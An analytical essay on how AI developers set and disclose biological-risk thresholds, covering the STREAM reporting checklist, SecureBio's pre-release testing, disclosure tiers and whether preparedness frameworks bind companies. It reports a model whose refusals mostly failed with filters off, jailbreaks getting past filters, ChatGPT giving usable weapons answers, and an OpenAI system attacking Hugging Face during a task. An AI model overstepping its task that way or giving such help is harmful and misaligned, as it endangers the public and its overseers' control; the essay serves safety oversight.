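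The objection that numbers would be arbitrary has more force. In the protein-binding test for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI proposed 50% correct as the level for concern (guessing would score 20%), but it could have defended several other numbers equally well. It argued that errors build up over the steps of a project, so a model becomes much more useful once its success rate at each step is fairly high. The arithmetic supports this general idea but not the 50% figure. A ten-step project succeeds about 0.1% of the time if each step works half the time (0.5¹⁰), and about 35% of the time if each step works nine times in ten, which would suggest a threshold nearer to 90%, with 50% as an early warning. On the other hand, a team with the money to test all five proteins will find the right one without any model.

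People may also trust a precise threshold more than they should. If the test has one question for each of the 492 binding sites in OpenAI's data, a score near 50% has a margin of error of at least 4 points either way, so 48% and 52% are practically the same result. If the threshold were 50%, readers may still treat 48% as safe and 52% as dangerous, and a company under commercial pressure may be tempted to do the same.

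Still, people could criticise the 50% threshold only because OpenAI had stated it and given its reasons. Even an arbitrary number limits what a company can say afterwards if the company fixes it beforehand, and the company can change it openly when it learns more. Where even a provisional number would be a pure guess, as was perhaps the case for Sequitur's first test, the developer can say so and still state its overall determination about the model. The difficulty of choosing a number is therefore a poor argument against making a determination, though it is a good one against a particular indicative threshold.

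The remaining defence of publishing scores without a threshold is that readers can judge for themselves. This has some merit, since a developer has a financial interest in the outcome and a specialist may well trust her own reading of the scores more than the company's. Labels can also draw attention away from the evidence, as when news reports repeat that a model is "High" and omit the tests. A determination given without scores, like Google's for Deep Think, is arguably less useful to a specialist than xAI's table.

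Readers can draw their own conclusions from published scores only if the scores mean what they appear to mean, and small differences in testing can change them. In October 2026, according to Infobae, OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the original test had allowed web search and the tests of the other models had not. The correction was small, and readers could use it because OpenAI explained it, but the 11-point gap between the two versions of Grok 4 on VCT came with no explanation. Outsiders also rarely see the threat model or the unpublished tests, so they judge with less evidence than the company had. A developer that wants readers to reach their own view can publish the scores, the test conditions and its own conclusion together.

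## Can outsiders check a developer's conclusion?

Outsiders can check a developer's conclusion by reading its account of the tests or by testing the model themselves. Most people can only read the model card, so what they can check depends on how much the developer wrote down. Independent testers can find faults that no card would reveal, but only if the developer gives them access. Even with full access, they cannot test whether the developer set its threshold at the right level.

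### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. It is a checklist of 28 criteria, in six groups, for what a developer should disclose about each chemical or biological benchmark in its model card.

| Group | Number of criteria | Example of what the developer should disclose |
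|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | Which scores would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key, and whether anyone checked it |
| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| The model's results | 3 | The margin of error and the number of runs |
| Comparison with people | 5 | How many experts took the test, and how long they had |
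| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For example, human and automated graders have separate criteria, and a developer has to either give an expert baseline or explain why it lacks one.

Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one point. For the criterion on what a score means, the developer must at least state whether the result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. Larkfield could meet this minimum for Heron by writing that a high score on the troubleshooting test is only a warning sign. To earn the full point, it would have to disclose its indicative threshold of 60%, explain why it chose that figure, and say that it did so before running the test.

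Under STREAM's interpretation criteria, a developer must state, along with its scores, what it concluded about the model's capability and risk and what it did as a result. It should also report any serious disagreements among its staff, how long they had to consider the results before release, and how soon a later model might reach a threshold. McCaslin and colleagues think a card gives enough information for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every applicable criterion. They still award half points for incomplete information because it is useful.

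Only information in the model card counts. If a developer reports a VCT score but leaves out the virologists' average, it loses credit even though SecureBio has published that average. This strict rule saves readers from assembling the evidence themselves. It adds work for developers, but McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

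STREAM grades only how well a developer reports its tests. A developer could earn full marks despite a badly designed test and a mistaken conclusion, as long as it described both well enough for readers to notice the problems. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

The first version of STREAM also covers only benchmarks, apart from some preliminary advice on trials with human participants. This is a serious gap for the upper thresholds. Even if Claude Mythos 5's benchmarks earned a perfect STREAM grade, readers would learn little about the interviews and team exercises behind Anthropic's conclusion on CB-2.

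### How three model cards scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 version) in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose these cards for being among the most detailed available that spring. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them with its checklist in mind.

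For most of the tests, two analysts graded the reporting separately, then all three authors met to resolve differences, occasionally by majority vote. They also sent their grades to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people might reasonably grade some items differently.

OpenAI's best-reported test, an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least in part. Anthropic's best-reported test, its selection from LAB-Bench, met 11 of 23, and Google's best-reported tests met 5 of 19. Reporting quality also varied within OpenAI's card, where the long-form questions on biological risk met only 8 of 22.

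The companies could have improved their cards considerably by copying each other. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card met the criterion in part or in full on at least one test, and for eight of those, at least one card met it in full. For VCT, Google gave confidence intervals but no expert baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline but no confidence intervals. A reader needs both to tell whether a model really beat the experts.

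An unexplained choice of method can also obscure progress. On the single-choice version of VCT that OpenAI used, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, but in SecureBio's harder format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the model card came out, so this was not concealment.

None of the three cards met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues draw attention to three of them:

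- None of the cards included an example question. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, for instance, but readers could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan.
- None fully described how the company had tried to get the best performance from its model, so a low score might reflect a half-hearted attempt.
- None stated what evidence would have falsified the company's conclusion about the model's capabilities.

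The missing falsification conditions matter most when a developer makes a determination. OpenAI used its indicative thresholds internally and Anthropic published most of its own, but neither explained how it would combine the results. Claude Opus 4 failed three of the rule-out tests, and even a reader who knew all of Anthropic's thresholds in advance could not have predicted Anthropic's decision on the model.

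McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a rule that would fill the gap. The developer raises a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. Two of the conditions are that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks and that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. The developer gives the rule to government institutes before starting its tests.

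Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to prefer judgement to a fixed rule. They ask only that companies announce beforehand an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. A company could still depart from this set as long as it did so openly.

Nobody seems to have published a similar grading of the 2026 cards. Reed and colleagues had the impression that cards were becoming more detailed, and OpenAI has since explained some of its indicative thresholds, as it did for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The falsification criterion still looks hard to meet, since Anthropic did not say which combination of results would have placed Mythos 5 above CB-2.

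Readers can seldom check a score against somebody else's measurement. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 public results from 5,816 models on tests of all kinds, not just biology. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% limit in about half of cases. Different settings may explain many of these gaps, but 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce the result.

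### SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated launch candidates on 6 November, and completed its final report on 13 November. It had 18 days in all, but only a week with the updated versions. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, four days after receiving the final report.

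SecureBio tested several versions of the same model with different safeguards. The production versions had all the safeguards that OpenAI planned to release. Another version had its biological filters switched off but could still refuse requests because of its training. A "railfree" version, which OpenAI did not release, had neither filters nor trained refusals for biology.

When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 earlier in the year, the model refused so often that SecureBio could only partly analyse the results of a protein-design test. A railfree version avoids this problem. Comparing the versions also shows whether a refusal comes from the filters or from the model's training.

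The most important finding came from a multi-step hazardous biology task. SecureBio found that the first version, with its filters off, refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier OpenAI models tested the same way had refused all of them. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio points out that an attacker could still apply some of that help to the dangerous material. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, even with its filters off.

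The production versions refused every request, so the fault was in the model's own refusals and not in the whole system. But a jailbreak may get past the filters, and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted users. Suppose the filters miss 5% of dangerous requests, and the filters and the model's refusals fail independently. If the model refuses 2.1% of requests, about 4.9% get an answer (0.05 × 0.979), compared with 0.05% if it refuses 99%. The railfree version scored 69.8% on the task, so the model could clearly do much of the work when it did not refuse.

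This is good evidence that independent testing before release can make a model safer. Readers of the finished card could not have found the fault, because it affected a version that OpenAI later replaced. The updated version's 100% is less conclusive, because OpenAI might have fixed the behaviour that SecureBio reported without fixing the model's response to similar requests. SecureBio tries to prevent this kind of problem across its tests by keeping some tasks entirely private, checking whether models do worse on them, and forbidding developers to train on any of its tests.

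### How independent is an independent tester?

SecureBio depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and some developers pay for its work. It follows AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments that it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. As SecureBio describes the standard, testers ask for model versions without safety filters or safety training, and state publicly which versions they received. They also say when their access was too limited to assess something important.

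AEF-1 also protects the tester's conclusions. SecureBio chooses its own methods, controls its analysis and refuses any payment that depends on the results. For some projects it asks companies to cover its costs, and it discloses whether they did. Developers see its report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but they cannot have a result removed because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio withholds anything, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

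These rules make it harder for a developer to influence a report, but they do not oblige any developer to allow an assessment. A company with a worrying model could choose not to invite SecureBio, or could give it too little time. A tester that wants to be invited back may also have a reason to be lenient, even if no payment depends on its findings. Illinois's future auditors will be in a stronger position because their audits will be compulsory, but they will not test models.

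SecureBio also reviewed its own assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against AEF-1. The review gives readers a clear list of promises to check its conduct against, but a review by someone else would be more convincing.

### Which claims can a tester confirm?

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outside assessments can confirm developers' safety claims, make the methods more independent and add expertise. It thinks they can help both to measure a model's capabilities and to evaluate its safeguards. A developer normally chooses its threshold before either step, so an outside assessment can confirm all the later work without examining the threshold itself.

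In the fullest version of Larkfield's card for Kestrel, novices' scores rose by a factor of 1.2, against a limit of 1.5. This version shows why outsiders have difficulty checking a developer's conclusion.

| Larkfield's claim | What a tester would need | What could still be in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel scored 64% on fault-finding | The questions and a version of Kestrel that does not refuse | Whether better prompts or tools would raise the score |
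| The ratio in the novice trial was 1.2 | The grading records, or enough money and time for a second trial | Whether other novices would benefit more |
| Larkfield chose the limit of 1.5 before the trial | A dated copy that someone else has kept | Whether Larkfield had already seen results from a pilot |
| Kestrel's safeguards block dangerous requests | Versions with and without each safeguard | Whether an untried method would get past them |
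| A limit of 1.5 is low enough | An estimate of how many attacks to expect and how much risk is acceptable | Most of the answer |

A tester who repeated the novice trial and got exactly 1.2 again would not learn whether the limit should have been 1.1. Similarly, SecureBio's results support OpenAI's view that GPT-6.2 Astra is close to its predecessor, but they cannot show that OpenAI was right to place the predecessor below Critical.

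Outsiders can challenge a published threshold without access to the model, as Ho and Berg did with Anthropic's upper limit for uplift. Testing is therefore no substitute for publishing the threshold and the reasons for it. A biosecurity specialist who has never used the model may notice that a score has little to do with the threat, which a tester checking whether the score is correct could miss.

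### Does fuller disclosure help attackers?

A developer has a good reason to keep some details of its biology tests secret. Publishing true information, such as a correct answer to a question about a dangerous experiment, can create a risk called an information hazard. Publication can also alert attackers to a form of misuse they had not considered, even if it does not explain how to carry it out.

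The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes different audiences for different details:

- The public can see the general method, the background of any participants, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, can also see complete threat models and detailed interpretations of the results.
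- Only those who need it, such as the developer, the tester and relevant government agencies, receive the most sensitive material, including private question sets and specific ways of exploiting a model.

These tiers give a developer little reason to publish scores without a determination. The Frontier Model Forum considers general risk levels, such as "high" or "critical", normally suitable for the public, and human baselines unlikely to increase the risk. A score on a specific laboratory skill probably gives an attacker at least as much information as an overall risk level. The Forum would, however, keep even a brief finding private if it revealed a specific new threat.

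Much of what STREAM asks developers to report is harmless to publish. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning how many people graded a test, how often they agreed or how wide the margin of error was. The risk is harder to judge for the test questions themselves and the methods used to get the model's best performance.

#### Redacted examples

A developer can publish a question with the dangerous parts removed. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, readers can see what kind of plan the model had to write, what equipment it could assume was available, and roughly how long the hidden passages are, but not the pathogen or the laboratory steps. They also learn from a note that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. With these details, readers can tell a demanding planning task from a quiz, but they can't judge whether the model's answer would work.

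Developers may also worry that the published question will end up in a future model's training data. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing one question carries much less of this risk than publishing the whole test. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum recommended publishing a redacted example. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Forum, but none of the three model cards that Reed and colleagues graded, released between April and June, contained one.

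#### Statements from people who have seen the details

Redaction works less well for elicitation, because an account of the best prompts and tools could serve as instructions for misuse. The Frontier Model Forum would share most of these details only within trusted networks, although it reports that many experts want them public. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the number of hours spent or the general type of tool. McCaslin and colleagues ask for more detail, but they let a developer leave out sensitive parts and still get full credit if an independent body has seen those parts and makes a statement about them in the card.

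According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute similarly argues for as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding dangerous datasets and techniques for bypassing safeguards.

An outside reviewer's statement is more useful when it confirms specific claims. For example, a reviewer could write, "Larkfield gave us its limit of 1.5 on 3 March, before the trial began, and we have checked the grading records." This would confirm two specific claims without revealing anything about the task, whereas readers would learn very little from "We have reviewed Larkfield's biology tests." Readers would still have to trust the reviewer, so they should also know how much it saw, how long it had and who paid for the work.

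#### Claims that a model lacks an ability

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outside reviewers need the details to check the claim, and if it is true, the test results should contain little that would help an attacker. The case for publishing only the overall risk level and keeping most of the evidence private is stronger when a model has crossed a threshold.

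The argument for openness is weaker when a model is below one threshold but above another, as OpenAI judges GPT-6.2 Astra to be. Transcripts of the model failing to invent a new threat could still contain useful advice about known ones. OpenAI could withhold the transcripts but publish how long its two experts spent with the model, how they judged its ideas and what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

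## Do formal thresholds bind the developers that set them?

Defenders of formal thresholds argue that they make a model card more trustworthy because they commit the developer to act. If Larkfield has promised not to release a model above its biological threshold without adequate safeguards, then once it reports that Heron has reached the threshold, it must pay for those safeguards or withhold the model. Publishing a table of scores alone would not commit it to either. But the promise means little if Larkfield can decide which safeguards are adequate, make exceptions and rewrite the rule.

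### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the final decision on a release to the chief executive or a designee. The same person appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group and decides what resources the safety work gets. The group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice or decide without it. Members serve one-year terms and need the leadership to reappoint them, which may discourage them from recommending delay too often.

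The board of directors is the main check on this power. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require the board to approve a release in advance. If directors object afterwards, OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but by then people will have used it.

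In November, OpenAI described its newer procedures in the post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The post says the Safety Advisory Group "may" also review the company's determinations. That sounds looser than the 2025 framework, in which the group assesses every release the framework covers, though the post may be referring to more routine decisions.

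The standard for safeguards is also open to interpretation. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI sets no numerical limit. It can argue that users cannot get the model to help them cause such harm, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. An appendix lists example safeguards for each argument, but OpenAI warns against treating them as a checklist.

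Suppose one in fifty dangerous requests gets past Heron's filters. One of Larkfield's advisers thinks this is acceptable because the company suspends the accounts involved within a day. Another points out that an attacker may need only a few answers. A rule that requires "sufficient" safeguards does not settle the disagreement, so a chief executive who wants to release Heron can side with the first adviser without breaking the rule. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the 2025 version clearly better than the one before, but similarly objects that OpenAI generally does not say how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

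OpenAI's leadership can also change the framework, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", but under the revised framework would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests with safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed, whereas a High rating now describes what the model can do without them. But outsiders can no longer point to a risk label above which OpenAI has promised not to release a model.

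### When a rival releases a comparable model

OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, strict filters on OpenAI's model protect fewer people. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release and conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

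These conditions still allow a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose Larkfield has adopted the same rule and blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 40%. Larkfield could drop to 45% and remain more protective than the rival. It would have to argue that the drop adds little risk, which it could do by saying that any sensible attacker would use the rival's model anyway. If the rival later improved to 90%, Larkfield would have to go above 90% again.

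Two companies that both follow the rule cannot lower each other's safeguards, because neither may have weaker safeguards than the other. But one careless competitor with a comparable model could lower the standard for both. The rule also requires OpenAI to know what the competitor's model can do. If the competitor publishes only scores, without saying whether the model reaches a threshold, OpenAI would have to test the model itself or guess.

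OpenAI can also take competitors into account without invoking this exception. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. OpenAI must announce it if it lowers the level of safeguards it requires, but it is less clear that it must say anything if the group accepts particular safeguards partly because the baseline has risen.

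### How Coggins and colleagues read the framework

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) studied what the framework permits, as opposed to what it appears to promise. They borrowed a method from the study of physical objects for judging how strongly an object pushes people towards or away from an action. A locked door prevents entry, while a speed bump only discourages fast driving. They classified each clause by whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action by OpenAI's leadership or board.

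An analysis of the framework found that it makes no demands of the developer. The framework requests tests for a small minority of the 24 types of AI risk in a catalogue compiled at MIT, and it allows the chief executive to skip the tests or overrule the safety advisers. Biological weapons are among the few risks it covers, so for biology the chief executive's power to do this matters more than the narrow coverage.

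Coggins and colleagues also conclude that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" abilities to cause severe harm. They cite o1, which OpenAI released after rating it medium for biological and chemical risk. This criticism is less persuasive, because any threshold lets a developer release models that fall below it. The objection is therefore that OpenAI set the threshold too high, which a clause-by-clause reading of the framework cannot establish. OpenAI says it dropped the "low" and "medium" labels because they did not affect its decisions.

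Their standard for a demand is also very strict. They observe that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but a statute is also only a document, and it binds people because somebody else can enforce it. When the analysis came out in September 2025, nobody outside OpenAI had an obvious way to enforce the framework. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This weakens the criticism but does not remove it, because a chief executive can still overrule the safety advisers in the way the framework permits without breaking it.

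The analysis gives readers a reason not to treat a High or Critical rating as a guarantee of how OpenAI will respond. It covers what the company could do, and does not show that its chief executive has ever overruled the advisers on biology.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it also made its strictest promise depend on its competitors. It had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever other companies did. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

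The case for this condition is that a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden and may achieve very little. If four companies offer equally capable models and one of them stops, attackers can use the other three. But a pause by a company well ahead of the others keeps a new ability out of everyone's reach for months.

This reasoning is weaker for biology than it appears. The old pledge applied when Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. If the other three companies have good filters, releasing a fourth model without them gives attackers something they could not get before, even if that model is no more capable than the rest. A company could avoid this by continuing development but delaying release, although somebody might still steal the model.

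The condition also requires judging who is ahead and by how much, and a developer that does not want to pause has an incentive to conclude that its lead is small.

### What ChatGPT told its users

Even if a developer follows its framework, the safeguards may not work well enough. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that some had received usable answers (summarised in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). The report drew on current and former employees of AI companies and on outside specialists. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some answers "deadly accurate". Some instructions were simple enough for a high-school student.

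According to Business Today, the newspaper also reported that OpenAI had internally labelled GPT-5 "potentially high-risk" after finding that people without advanced training could use it to get information about biological hazards. This is consistent with OpenAI's public statement in August 2025 that it was treating GPT-5 as High as a precaution, so the report is not evidence that OpenAI hid a biological rating at release.

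It raises more doubt about the safeguards that the rating was supposed to bring. Business Today reports that they blocked most of the requests, but some users still got step-by-step answers. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons, which are generally less dangerous than a pathogen that can spread. It is also unclear which model gave each answer. ChatGPT ran on several models that summer, and OpenAI did not treat the older ones as High, so some of the answers may have come from models that the strictest safeguards did not cover.

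OpenAI suspended the users' accounts but did not notify the authorities. It told the newspaper that it refers cases to the police when it considers the danger credible and real. The Preparedness Framework mentions bans and better channels to law enforcement only as examples of possible safeguards, so OpenAI did not clearly break it by suspending the accounts without notifying the police. The suspensions also fit an argument the framework accepts, that monitoring can stop dangerous users before they do too much harm. Whether OpenAI stopped these users in time depends on what they had already learned.

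The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The concern is legitimate, but the instruction shows how much the framework leaves to managers. The framework requires safeguards for a model rated High, but does not specify how many researchers OpenAI should be willing to turn away to stop one more dangerous request.

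### Filters that missed 50,000 contractors

Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026 that for eleven months its biological filters had not covered everyone who used its models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considers this the most serious disclosure in the report.

Anthropic hires contractors through outside firms to help train its models by talking to them and rating the answers. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on these conversations. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

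The cause was a software setting meant for Anthropic's own staff. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed suspicious conversations as they happened. Anthropic relied on the outside firms to vet the contractors. It admits that many of these firms could not have stopped even the attackers it has in mind for CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, and thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the firms.

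Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything people had typed on these platforms during the period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model with dangerous requests, and the remaining 62 came from other use.

Finding only 62 unexplained conversations is somewhat reassuring, because an open and widespread effort to get help with weapons would probably have produced more. But a flag shows only that somebody typed something alarming, not that they meant harm or received useful help, so the 62 conversations can't be counted as attempted attacks. The search could also have missed a careful attacker. Someone who asked why their cell cultures kept dying would have looked like any other biologist, and the contractor's job was to ask the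 model questions.

The Risk Report also raised one of Anthropic's ratings from "very low" in February to "low". This rating measures the chance that a model acting against its developer's wishes causes a catastrophe in a high-stakes setting, not the harm done by the missing filters.

Anthropic had followed its policy as written when it activated the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, but the safeguards had a gap. To find it, an auditor would have had to ask for a list of everyone with access to the models and check which filters applied to each group. Neither the model card nor STREAM's checklist would have revealed the gap, and a tester with access to the public version would have found the filters working normally.

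### Where thresholds did change what developers did

These cases can also support the opposite conclusion, that thresholds work well enough to expose failures. The contractors' access was a lapse because Anthropic had committed to filtering biological requests once a model might have reached CBRN-3. Anthropic then judged the outside firms against CB-1 and published the unflattering result. A developer with no threshold could have given 50,000 contractors unfiltered access without breaking any rule of its own, and would have had less reason to look for the problem or report it.

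The defence has limits. Even with the threshold in place, Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months, and the public learned of it about four months after the filters came on. The disclosure also depended on the company being willing to describe its own mistake.

There is better evidence that thresholds lead developers to add safeguards in the first place. Anthropic accepted higher computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions when it activated ASL-3. OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that it needed them. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls this a "significant step". Both companies might have added some filters anyway, as xAI did for Grok 4 without a capability threshold. But Anthropic and OpenAI had said in advance that a model at this level would need safeguards, and they added them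 while the evidence that their models had reached it was still ambiguous.

The most disruptive example comes from cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had concluded this only the night before. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the model's weights. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the affected work was still on hold eleven days later, as was OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial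 and error). Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

The threshold does not fully explain this. In July, an OpenAI system had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete a task. OpenAI had already paused some of its work because of that attack, which did not involve Astra, and would presumably have tightened its security regardless of its framework. It later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That decision shows that OpenAI is willing to delay a release, but not that a capability threshold caused the delay. The August pause is stronger evidence that thresholds affect OpenAI's decisions, because the company tied it directly to the possibility that Astra had reached Critical.

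OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, 25 days after its first warning. The Preparedness Framework requires a halt in development for a Critical model, but only until OpenAI has written a standard for safeguards that it considers adequate. In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The update had apparently not appeared by 1 September, so outsiders could not compare OpenAI's handling of Astra with a standard it had set beforehand.

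The same rule applies to biology, where OpenAI is already preparing for a model that reaches the Critical threshold. If OpenAI publishes the safeguards such a model would need before it has one, readers can check whether it follows them.
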